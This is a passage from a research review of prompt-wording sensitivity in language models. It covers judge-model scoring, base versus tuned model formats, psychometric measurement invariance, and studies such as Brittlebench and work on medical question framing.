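If judge models replace rules for scoring answers, their own sensitivity to wording matters. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) reply directly to Hua and colleagues on this point. They tested 25 judge models on 880 items from four tasks. Each item came with two differently worded instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They sent each instruction twice so that they could subtract the judge's disagreement with itself when the wording stayed the same.

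Rewording the instruction reduced agreement by 18.1 points when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. The loss was 5.7 points for judging whether a statement was true, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Bellibatlu and colleagues consider 2 points the smallest meaningful effect, and only the first two losses were clearly above that after allowing for the similarity of models from the same company. Much of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale, and grouping the ratings into high and low reduced the loss to 7.4 points. Nobody independently checked that the paired instructions call for the same judgement.

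*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two OpenAI judges on 29 tasks, asking them 50 times which of two responses was better. With an identical prompt, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's usual one. The study then reworded the prompt for ten of the tasks and collected 20 verdicts per wording. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these changes could be due to chance, because the responses were deliberately close in quality. The reworded prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so it was not a pure paraphrase.

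The judges in both studies had a harder task than the judge used by Hua and colleagues. They had to assess truth or quality without a reference answer, while Hua and colleagues' judge only had to decide whether a reply matched the correct answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that judges without a reference answer agreed poorly with human graders, and recommended giving them one. Hua and colleagues also kept the judge's instruction fixed within each benchmark, so its wording could not have created or removed differences between the twelve templates.

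However, their own results show that the choice of judge can matter. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash had a standard deviation across templates of 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged the replies and 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own. The other six models' figures barely changed. A study of wording sensitivity should therefore use at least two judges and have people check a sample of replies under every wording.

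### Base models and the answer format

Scoring is a particular problem when comparing base and tuned models, because base models often don't answer in the required form. Suppose a base model and its tuned version both favour the right option on 60% of questions, whatever the wording. Under one template, a text-matching program finds an answer in 95% of the base model's replies. Under another, the base model often continues with more questions instead of answering, and the program finds an answer in only 40%. If these failures are unrelated to difficulty, the base model scores 57% and 24%, an accuracy spread of 33 points. The tuned version always answers in the required form, so it scores 60% both times and its spread is zero.

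Tuning only taught the model to answer in the required form, but this makes it look as if tuning removed a large sensitivity to wording. Users benefit from the change because they need an answer, but it is not evidence that wording affects the model's choice between options any less.

This problem is more than hypothetical, as the large effect of adding one solved question to the Llama 2 base model's prompt suggests.

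Researchers have long used forced choice for base models because it avoids missing answers. But if it scores only the first token, it can misjudge a tuned model that opens with a phrase such as "That would be". First-token scoring can therefore hide the benefit of tuning, while text matching tends to exaggerate it.

Scoring each reply in two ways can separate wrong answers from failures to follow the format. *TCMQA* (2026), a benchmark on traditional Chinese medicine, takes a written answer and a first-token answer from the same reply. If only the first-token answer is correct, the model could probably identify the correct answer but failed to follow the format. A study of instruction tuning could use both scores under every wording and report how often each model gave a valid answer.

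Another option is to start both models' replies with a phrase such as "My answer is", so that the next token should be the answer, but this doesn't always work. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten tuned models play survey respondents and varied the labels and order of the answer options. For the largest models, chance-corrected agreement between versions was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.32 with that opening phrase. It was 0.74 when the model had to write one of the permitted options in a fixed format, and 0.76 when it answered freely and then classified its own reply. Forcing a model to write a permitted option would also prevent a base model from writing something other than an answer, though the study included no base models.

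## Testing whether different wordings measure the same thing

Measures such as accuracy spread, item-level agreement and POSIX show how much a model's answers change after a rewording, but not whether the reworded questions still measure the same thing. A paraphrased questionnaire about extraversion could give the same average score as the original but no longer separate extraverts from introverts. Psychologists check for this with tests of measurement invariance, which show whether a questionnaire works the same way in different groups, such as men and women or speakers of two languages.

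### Meredith's definition

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, calls a set of scores X measurement invariant if

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

for all values of x, w and v. Here w is a person's level of the trait that the test should measure, v is the group the person belongs to, and F is the distribution of scores. In words, once we know someone's level of the trait, knowing their group tells us nothing more about how they will answer. Two equally extraverted people should be equally likely to agree with "I am talkative", whichever group they come from.

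The groups can still differ in the trait. If one group is more extraverted, its scores on a good test should be higher. Invariance only rules out score differences between groups among people who have the same level of the trait.

In an experiment on wording, v can be the wording a respondent received. The definition then requires that respondents with the same level of the trait answer alike, apart from chance, whichever wording they received.

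### Intercepts, loadings and three levels of invariance

Nobody can observe extraversion directly, so researchers infer it from how the answers to several questions vary together. The usual factor model for the answer to question i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

The trait is ξ, which corresponds to Meredith's w. The intercept αᵢ is the average answer of people whose trait level is zero, and researchers usually set zero at the average trait level of one group. The loading λᵢ is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, and εᵢ is random error.

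Researchers test three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

- Same structure (configural invariance): the same questions belong to the same traits in every group.
- Equal loadings (metric invariance): a one-unit difference in the trait changes the answers by the same amount in every group.
- Equal intercepts (scalar invariance): people with the same level of the trait give the same average answer in every group.

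Comparing the average trait levels of two groups requires all three. Meredith's strict form also requires the random errors to have the same variance in every group.

The table shows how two paraphrases could fail the test. It gives the average answers to one invented question on a five-point scale, for respondents with low, average and high extraversion.

| Extraversion | Original: 3 + 0.8ξ | Paraphrase A: 3.5 + 0.8ξ | Paraphrase B: 3 + 0.2ξ |
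|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

Paraphrase A raises every answer by half a point, so its intercept is higher than the original's. Its loading is the same, which means it separates introverts from extraverts as well as the original does, and researchers can use it to rank respondents. But if one group answered the original and another answered paraphrase A, the second group would look more extraverted than it is.

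Paraphrase B makes the answer a much weaker indicator of extraversion, because the gap between the low and high respondents shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.4. A split-ballot experiment could show no difference between the wordings, because the average answer is 3.0 under both if the respondents' average extraversion is zero.

The standard test can also miss a change like the one in paraphrase A. Suppose a new instruction raises the answers to every question in a questionnaire by 0.4 points, and every loading is 0.8. A model with equal intercepts then fits perfectly, because a half-unit increase in the respondents' average extraversion would raise the answers by the same amount. Researchers can prevent this if the same respondents answered both wordings, or if respondents were randomly assigned to one. The average trait level must then be the same for both wordings, apart from sampling error,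 so the analyst can set the two averages equal in the model.

### How to read the result

To run the test, researchers fit the factor model to all groups at once. They begin with separate loadings and intercepts for each group, then force the loadings to be equal, and then the intercepts as well. After each step they check whether the model fits the data noticeably worse. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI):

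CFI = 1 − (χ²_model − df_model) / (χ²_null − df_null)

The statistic χ² measures the mismatch between a model and the data, and df is its degrees of freedom. The null model assumes that the questions are unrelated. The best possible CFI is 1, and researchers often treat 0.90 as acceptable and 0.95 as good.

Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, used this test on simulated respondents. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to impersonate 331 British people of given ages and genders and fill in a 25-item questionnaire about their confidence with digital technology. They compared the 153 simulated men with the 178 simulated women. The CFI was .954 with the same structure for both groups, .953 with equal loadings and .932 with equal intercepts.

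Cipriani and colleagues accept a level of invariance if the CFI falls by no more than .010. Requiring equal loadings lowers it by .001, well within the limit. Requiring equal intercepts lowers it by .021, more than twice the limit, so a simulated man and a simulated woman with the same confidence would give different average answers to some of the questions. Cipriani and colleagues nevertheless count their hypothesis of invariance as supported, and they describe the invariance across gender as full in their abstract.

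Cipriani and colleagues compared genders in this test, so the result does not show whether different wordings measure the same thing. They used three differently worded prompts for each simulated person but averaged the answers before the analysis. If they kept the separate answers, they could rerun the test to compare the three prompts.

In studies of people, researchers often treat translations as different wordings of one test. For example, *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) compares English and Chinese versions of a questionnaire about how empathetic a technology seems. The CFI fell from .974 to .971 and then to .964. Both drops are within the limit of .010, so researchers have reasonable grounds for comparing average scores across the two versions.

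### Wordings as groups, then base and tuned models as groups

A study of instruction tuning would need to apply the test in two ways.

The groups are the wordings, and the respondents are many models, each of which answers both the original questionnaire and a paraphrase. If the loadings differ, the paraphrase has changed how well the questions track the trait. If only the intercepts differ, the paraphrase has made some answers easier to give without changing what the questions measure. Running the analysis separately for base and tuned models would show whether the differences between wordings are smaller after tuning.

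When the groups are base and tuned models, the wording stays the same, and the test checks whether the questionnaire measures the same trait in both. It may not, because multiple-choice questions can measure a tuned model's knowledge but partly measure a base model's ability to answer in the right format. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a prompt intended to measure uncertainty instead measures one model's policy on refusing requests.

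This second use of the test matters because the size of a wording effect depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a paraphrase raises answers by 0.4 points in both base and tuned models, but the loading is 0.4 in the base models and 0.8 in the tuned ones. The shift is then equivalent to one unit of the trait in the base models and half a unit in the tuned models, so tuning halved the effect relative to the trait even though the effect in raw points stayed the same.

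Unequal loadings can also make sensitivity appear to change. Suppose base and tuned models both answer the original question and paraphrase B as in the table above, but tuning raises average extraversion from 0 to 1. The base models average 3.0 under both wordings, so they show no wording effect. The tuned models average 3.8 and 3.2, an effect of 0.6 points. Comparing averages would suggest that tuning made the models more sensitive to wording, when it only raised their extraversion to a level where the two wordings give different answers.

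### Few models and dependent answers

The main practical obstacle is the number of respondents. Cipriani and colleagues cite guidelines that recommend ten respondents per question, or at least about 300, for exploring the structure of a new questionnaire. Studies of language models usually have far fewer. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) develops a questionnaire specifically for language models, but even it covers only 25 of them.

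Many more models exist, but they are not independent. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) points out that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them derived from a few pre-trained ones. Three hundred variants of Llama would provide much less information than 300 unrelated models. It is also unclear what population such a sample would represent.

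The two sets of answers in each comparison are also dependent. The usual test assumes that the groups contain different respondents, but here the same models answer both wordings, and each tuned model was trained from a base model. Psychologists face the same problem when people take a test twice, and Wu, Li and Zumbo say that researchers should check for invariance when comparing the same respondents at different times. The usual solution is to fit one factor model to both sets of answers and let the errors on matching questions correlate, since a model that gives an unusual answer to "Is talkative" will probably also give an unusual answer to "Has a lot to say".

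Researchers can get more respondents by having one model play many personas. Cipriani and colleagues did this, but they warn that it treats the randomness in repeated samples from a single model as differences between people. Such a test can show whether a questionnaire tracks the personas that one model plays, but not whether it would work across models.

### A questionnaire can be consistent without measuring the trait

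Even a perfect result would not prove that a model has the trait. If models differ mainly in how readily they agree with any statement, their answers to all the questions will vary together. The factor model may then fit well, with equal loadings under every wording, because each wording measures the same tendency to agree.

Questionnaires use reversed items to check for consistent answers. Someone who agrees with "I am an extrovert" should disagree with "I am an introvert", but *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) cites work in which models agreed with both.

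*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) turns this check into a measurement. Suppose a respondent's average answer is θ + b on ordinary items and −θ + b on reversed items, where θ is the trait and b is the tendency to agree. If the two are unrelated, the covariance between the averages across respondents is

Cov(θ + b, −θ + b) = σ_b² − σ_θ²

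The covariance is negative if the respondents differ more in the trait and positive if they differ more in the tendency to agree. The study compared 20,993 people with 56 tuned models. According to a summary in *GYROval* (2026), the covariance had opposite signs in people and models. Response bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variance in people's answers and 81% to 90% of the variance in the models'.

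The expected structure can also be missing. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), five models answered a questionnaire about how students manage their own learning. The questionnaire's intended five-factor structure fit their answers poorly, with CFIs between .71 and .83, when the usual minimum is .90. When the structure fits this poorly, there is no point in comparing loadings or intercepts.

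### Should models take human tests at all?

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests to evaluate AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. Similarly, developers of a personality test choose its questions and scoring for a particular human population, which does not include language models.

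They also argue that human-like scores are poor evidence of human-like traits. Average scores on a five-point personality scale are often near the middle. A model that gives the same answer to every question will also score near the middle, because the reversed items cancel out the others. A study that compares only averages is therefore unlikely to show that a model lacks the trait.

Their example is the statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring the loadings gives the share of variation that the trait explains, 36% for the people and 6% for GPT-4.

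This example is weaker evidence than it looks. The 100 runs used one model with one prompt, so they differed only by chance and because earlier chance answers stayed in the conversation, whereas the 470 people differed in personality. Low loadings across these runs therefore do not show that the statement would fail to distinguish between models. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is disputable, but report that other versions of the experiment, including some with personas, also failed to show invariance.

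Other researchers would keep the human tests but require evidence that they work. Lin proposes that the evidence required should depend on the claim. A researcher who uses a model to label texts needs to show that the labels are accurate. A researcher who describes a model's personality also needs consistent results across equivalent prompts, a sound factor structure and sensible relations with other measures. Lin adds that researchers who compare several models, model versions or systematically varied prompts may need to establish invariance first.

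*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defends borrowing psychologists' methods without assuming that models have minds. It defines a trait as a systematic pattern in a model's responses. Human questionnaires do not always pass tests of invariance either. *GYROval* points out that an established index of people's values lacks invariance across countries, and that Christian Welzel, who created the index, rejects strict invariance requirements.

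Sühr and colleagues have the better case on claims that a model is extraverted or intelligent, especially since so much of the models' variation seems to be response bias. A study of wording sensitivity can avoid much of the dispute because it doesn't need such claims. It only needs something that the answers should reflect, such as the ability to solve a certain kind of problem or the persona that a prompt describes.

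### The closest tests so far

No published study appears to have tested language models for measurement invariance across paraphrases, or between base and tuned models. Ye and colleagues note that discussions of measurement invariance mostly concern using models to test people, rather than testing the models themselves.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, come close to comparing wordings, but their prompts also differed in content. They asked models to answer personality questions as particular people, and varied how much information the prompt gave about each person. With one questionnaire, the questions generally grouped into the same five traits whatever the prompt contained, except in one of the four models. When they compared the models' answers with those of the real people, no comparison showed equal loadings.

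A study of translated tests has a design that would suit paraphrases better. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested 102 tuned models on 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and 103 tuned models on 400 general-knowledge questions in seven. For each language, they estimated how the chance of a correct answer depends on a model's ability:

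P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ converts log-odds to a probability, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Discrimination corresponds to the loading in the factor model. Difficulty and discrimination together determine the intercept.

Difficulty correlated moderately between languages, with an average correlation of 0.48 for the mathematics problems and 0.47 for the general-knowledge questions. For discrimination, the average was only about 0.10 on both tests. Estimates from separate halves of the models agreed strongly within each language, so imprecise estimates don't explain the difference.

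Dhar and colleagues also checked individual questions. After allowing for some languages being harder overall, they found that the instability came from particular questions that became easier or harder in translation. An average over the whole test would not show this.

A translation changes much more than a paraphrase does, including how well the model knows the language, so these figures probably overstate the effect of rewording within one language. They still suggest that researchers should check discrimination as well as average accuracy. Replacing the 11 languages with 11 paraphrases would test the effect of rewording directly. Using the same design to study instruction tuning would also require a large sample of base models, which would be harder to assemble.

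In *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer gave a model the same rating task in 100 wordings, ranging from a 32-word telegraphic instruction to 563 words of Shakespearean prose. The choice of wording had little effect on the correlations between measurements. However, a correlation stays the same if a wording raises every rating by one point. The result is therefore some evidence that loadings are similar across wordings, but not that intercepts are.

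### Comparing the effect of wording with the effect of a persona

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's answers depend on wording compared with what the questionnaire is supposed to measure. This addresses the question behind invariance testing, although they did not test for invariance itself. They gave two personality questionnaires to 13 tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt described one of five personas, such as a 28-year-old who enjoys street photography and yoga. The answers should depend on the persona, not on how the prompt expresses it.

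They wrote or collected five versions of each of four parts of the prompt:

- the description of the persona
- the instruction, such as to rate how much a statement applies or to say how far one agrees with it
- the questionnaire item, such as "Is talkative", "Has a lot to say" or "Is often chatting"
- the symbols for the five answers, such as 1 to 5, A to E or I to V

All the combinations together give 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125 prompts for each item. For each prompt, the researchers read the probabilities the model assigns to the five answer symbols. The answers these probabilities imply can differ from the answers the model would write.

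They compared two answer distributions P and Q with the Wasserstein distance:

W₁(P, Q) = Σₖ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|

The sum runs over the first four points of the scale, and F(k) is the probability of an answer at point k or below. The distance is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other, where each movement is the amount of probability multiplied by the number of steps it moves. If a rewording shifts 20% of the probability from "neutral" to "strongly agree", two steps away, the distance is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. A measure that ignored the order of the answers would treat a shift to "agree" as equally large.

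On the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item personality questionnaire, the average distance between answers to two equivalent prompts ranged from 0.50 steps for Ministral 3 3B to 1.05 for Qwen3 0.6B. In most models, changing the instruction or the answer symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the item or the persona did.

To compare these effects with the effect of the persona, Schwager and colleagues calculated how much of the total variation each part explains:

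R² = (SS_total − SS_within) / SS_total

SS_total is based on the squared distances between all pairs of prompts. SS_within uses only pairs that share the same version of the part in question. If prompts with the same persona produce much more similar answers than prompts in general, SS_within is small and the persona explains a lot. The artefact share is then

artefact share = R²_wording and format / (R²_wording and format + R²_persona)

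where the first term adds up the R² of the four parts that should not matter. For example, if the persona explains 20% of the variation and the other four parts explain 15%, 10%, 3% and 2%, the artefact share is 30/50, or 60%. The remaining 50% of the variation comes from combinations of parts and does not enter the calculation.

For many items on the Big Five Inventory, the artefact share was above 50%, so wording and format together explained more variation than the persona. The persona explained more of the variation in larger models, but some items were still above 50% even at 14 billion parameters. On the other questionnaire, which covers narcissism, psychopathy and readiness to manipulate people, the typical item had an artefact share between 80% and 100% in most models.

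These shares need careful interpretation because the artefact share combines the effects of four parts, while the other share covers only the persona. If all five had equal effects, the artefact share would be 80%. When it is 50%, each of the four parts has, on average, a quarter of the persona's effect.

The artefact share also depends on which personas the researchers choose. A description of someone who likes yoga and photography gives little information about whether she manipulates people. A careful human reader might give similar answers to that questionnaire for all five personas, and the artefact share would then be high even if wording had only a small effect. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their personas may contain too little information about some of the traits. Personas that clearly differ in the trait would make the comparison fairer.

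Some of the rewordings also change the meaning. For example, one version of the photographer's description leaves out her age and adds "the heavy weight of economic pressure". But rewording the persona had one of the smallest effects in most models, so this can't account for the main result. Invalid answers can't account for it either, because Qwen3 8B and 14B assigned at least 97% of their probability to the permitted symbols, and their answers still differed by about 0.6 steps between equivalent prompts.

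The study included no base models. Schwager and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning might be part of the problem, because the persona may have less effect on a model that has learned to follow format instructions closely. Running the same 3,125 prompts on base and tuned versions of one model would test this.

### Why a test needs changes that matter

The smallest Llama model in the study, Llama 3.2 1B, shows how a low sensitivity score can mislead. Changing some parts of its prompt had almost no effect on its answers, so it would have looked very robust on a test that varied only those parts. But the persona also explained almost none of the variation in its answers, and the answer symbols had most of the influence. Schwager and colleagues conclude that the model was failing to process the parts it seemed robust to.

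The same failure can appear in the factor model. If a language model's answers don't depend on a question's content, its loading is zero under every wording. Its loadings are therefore equal, and if its intercepts are equal too, it meets the conditions for invariance even though its answers don't measure the factor.

A test of wording sensitivity therefore needs a control set of changes that should alter the answer. The table shows invented average shifts on a five-point scale for a base model and two tuned versions of it.

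| Model | After a paraphrase | After a change of meaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Tuned version A | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.17 |
| Tuned version B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

Version B has the smallest shift after a paraphrase, so a test without a control would rank it as the most robust. But it responds less to all changes, and its ratio is the same as the base model's. Only version A has become better at distinguishing a change of wording from a change of meaning.

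If researchers measure both shifts in log-odds, sharpness also affects the ratio less, because sharpening multiplies both shifts by the same number. The ratio becomes unreliable when the shift after a change of meaning is close to zero, as it would be for a model that ignores the question, so researchers should also report the two shifts themselves.

The control, an edit that changes the item's meaning, should be about as large as the paraphrase. Swapping a whole persona replaces dozens of words, which might change a model's answer even if changing a single important word would not. For the item "Is talkative", the paraphrase could be "Is often chatting", which should not change the answer, and the control could be "Is seldom talkative", which should reverse it. Fierro and colleagues included such a control when they negated the input, but most other comparisons between base and tuned models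 did not. Those comparisons cannot rule out that a model's answers became more stable because they depended less on the question's meaning.

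## Wording sensitivity in models people use now

Many of the models people use every day are commercial, and their developers rarely release the base versions. Tests of these models can therefore measure how sensitive they are to wording after instruction tuning, but not how much the tuning reduced that sensitivity.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) showed that earlier models were very sensitive to wording. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, most of which had more than 175 hand-checked paraphrases of the instruction. On each of 15 tasks, they found two paraphrases that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of one version of Flan-T5 by 28% on average and raised that of a larger version by 46%. These are extreme cases. 175 paraphrases form about 15,000 pairs, and they tested each paraphrase on only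 100 questions, so some pairs would disagree by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because accuracy differed significantly between paraphrases on 21 of the 25 tasks where they tested this.

### Eight newer models

*Brittlebench*, which researchers at Meta released in March 2026 and revised in October, covers newer models. It includes GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors to the two commercial models. The researchers changed questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways:

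- Word-level changes add typos or extra spaces, split or merge words, or delete small words such as "of".
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Additions give the prompt a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement.
- Paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, change the vocabulary, the sentence structure or anything that keeps the meaning.

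The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under five of these changes. A negative figure means accuracy rose. The paraphrase column covers changes to sentence structure, which reduced accuracy more than the other two kinds of paraphrase in every model that lost accuracy.

| Model | Paraphrase | Persona | Typos | Extra spaces | Quotation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
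| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 1.2 | 16.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.2 | 0.8 | 9.3 | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −2.4 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.8 | 14.8 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 21.6 |

Natural paraphrases had little effect on the average accuracy of seven of the eight models. *Brittlebench* raises the possibility that GPT-4o made some questions easier by putting them into more standard language.

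GPT-5 is the exception, but its result is hard to interpret. It lost 3.7 points even when the only change was spaces around punctuation marks, and about 4 points with either a persona or an emotional appeal. Such similar losses from such different changes suggest a shared cause other than wording, perhaps an unusually good baseline run. The researchers ran each version only once, so they cannot rule this out. The loss from paraphrasing also varied widely across benchmarks. Resampling the six benchmarks gives an interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points, which is possible only if GPT-5 lost more than 12 points on at least one benchmark and less than 1 on another.

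### Damaged text and unreadable answers

The larger losses mostly came from prompts that few people would write. The typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of being misspelt. The extra-space setting inserts up to ten spaces after roughly one character in ten, often inside a word. A judge model flagged only five of 2,400 questions with word-level damage as missing information needed for the answer. A careful reader could therefore work out nearly all of them, so the losses count as sensitivity. But they measure tolerance of corrupted text, not the ability to recognise that two ordinary phrasings ask the same question.

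Word-level changes to the prompt cut Qwen 3 32B's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from 37.2% to 0.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied split words from the prompt into their programs, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which cannot run. The intended logic was often intact, so the lower scores are poor evidence that the models misunderstood the request.

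Some of the other losses probably come from scoring errors. When the prompt included solved examples, quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. That is far below chance, so the scoring program must have failed to extract an answer from many replies.

Llama 3.3 70B's low baseline score in mathematics in *Brittlebench* probably also reflects the prompt format or the scoring more than the model's ability. It solved only 53.8% of the unchanged problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and additions to the prompt raised this to 65.6%. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) gave 500 GSM8K problems to Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, and it solved 82.6%. They asked for step-by-step reasoning and used a judge model to score the answers.

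Reasoning in writing before answering helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly. Its average loss from three kinds of word-level damage fell from 2.8 points to 2.4. In the main results, the same three kinds of damage lowered its score by 5.1 points on average. The reasoning analysis left out questions for which the program found no answer, which may explain part of the difference. It also pooled all the questions, so the largest benchmarks counted for more.

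### Changes in ranking

The 63% figure that Tran cites from *Brittlebench* includes any change, however small, in the order of the six open models on a benchmark. With paraphrases, the average rank correlation between the original order and the new one was 0.84 to 0.89. Swapping two neighbouring models in a list of six gives 0.94, so a typical paraphrase changed the order about as much as two or three such swaps. Line breaks and quotation marks changed it much more, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.67.

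*Brittlebench* also calculates how much of the variation in correctness comes from changes to the prompt. This share, which Srikanth and colleagues call PVAP, was about half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. For a model with 75% accuracy, a share of a quarter means that two randomly chosen versions of a question differ in correctness about 9% of the time (2 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.25). Because the calculation pools natural and damaged prompts, and harsher damage would raise the share, it does not measure how often an ordinary paraphrase changes the result.

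### Questions about health

Patients' questions are a more natural test, and consistent answers matter more for them. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) built 6,614 pairs of positive and negative questions about medical treatments, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered both questions in each pair using the same clinical trial abstracts. A judge model recorded whether each answer described the medical outcome as higher, lower or the same with the treatment, or as uncertain.

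The researchers also asked the positive question twice to measure how often answers changed when the wording did not. The two answers agreed 76.2% of the time, so the models contradicted themselves on nearly 24% of pairs. Answers to a positive and a negative question agreed 72.0% of the time, so negative framing reduced agreement by a further 4.2 points. Agreement was lower with the changed framing in all eight models.

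The effect was larger in four-turn conversations, where agreement fell from 78.4% to 70.7%. But in these conversations the user also mentioned a friend's good or bad experience and then announced a decision to accept or avoid the treatment, which added social pressure to the rewording.

Even the single questions are not exact paraphrases. "Is X safe for Y?" and "Is X dangerous for Y?" ask about different things, although the trials support the same conclusion whichever one the patient asks. The comparison also lacks a control, because Yun and colleagues did not ask the negative question twice. If answers to negative questions vary more, agreement would fall even if the framing did not push the answers in a particular direction.

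The study's closest equivalent to a paraphrase is the change from technical to plain language, such as "womb cancer" for "uterine carcinosarcoma". Answers to positive and negative questions agreed about equally often in both styles (71.9% in plain language and 71.5% in technical). Framing therefore mattered about as much in either style, but these rates don't measure whether a plain question gets the same answer as its technical counterpart.

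Another health study is weaker evidence about current models. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 exam questions per condition. GPT-3.5's rate of valid responses fell from 99.2% to 96.1% when words changed and to 94.2% when sentence structure changed. At least one of the substitutions was not a synonym, since it replaced "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope".

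### A check with carefully screened paraphrases

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, tested four models in October 2026 and found no statistically reliable effect of paraphrasing. They study whether models attend first to a person or animal in little danger, or to an object about to be damaged. In one prompt, steady rain falls on a spaniel in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour, and the model must choose which to move under an awning first.

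They produced and screened the paraphrases in four steps:

1. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of 285 prompts once. Its instructions were to keep all the physical facts, the numbers and the order of the two options, and to add no hazards or moral rules.
2. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, independently compared each rewrite with the original. They judged whether the meaning and the constraints were the same, whether the English was natural, and whether the wording had really changed.
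3. The researchers discarded a rewrite if either model rejected it on any of these points, and they repaired none. This left 262.
4. They read 50 of the paraphrases themselves and found no changes of meaning.

Each model answered every accepted paraphrase four times. The table shows how often it chose the person or animal first, and how much that rate changed.

| Model | Rate with original prompts | Change in points (95% interval) |
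|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to 0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 2.1 (−4.8 to 9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | −1.0 (−5.6 to 3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | −5.6 (−22.3 to 9.8) |

All four intervals include zero, but they also include effects as large as the framing effect in the health study. For Jev, a model that returns a choice instead of text, even a 20-point drop is compatible with the data. These are changes in averages, like the small paraphrase losses in *Brittlebench*, and averages can hide opposite changes on individual prompts.

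### Why the results differ

Screening explains part of the difference. *Brittlebench* accepted a changed prompt if the question still had the same recoverable answer, so garbled text could pass. Li and colleagues also required natural English, which would have excluded most of the damaged prompts, and the same meaning, which would have excluded many of the health questions. Where the two studies used similar changes, their results are close. Natural paraphrases had little effect on average in most of the models.

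Thakur and colleagues show how much the result can depend on which model screens the rewordings and judges the answers. They reworded each problem about 20 times on average and counted the problems that a model solved in the original wording but failed in at least one other. The average over eight models and three benchmarks was 45.9% of problems. It was 36.2% when the same model as before wrote the rewordings but a different one screened them and judged the answers.

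Their leading example also suggests that they missed some faulty rewordings. The original problem states that one book is 5 mm thinner than another, but the rewording asks how much thinner it is. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, replied that it had too little information, which would be correct if the rewording no longer gave the figure.

Sensitivity to wording also depends on the task. The prompts in the October check state the event, the delay and both options, which leaves little for a model to infer. The health questions required models to weigh evidence from several trials. The models gave conflicting answers to identical questions, which suggests that they were often close to evenly split between answers, so a change in wording could more easily change the result.

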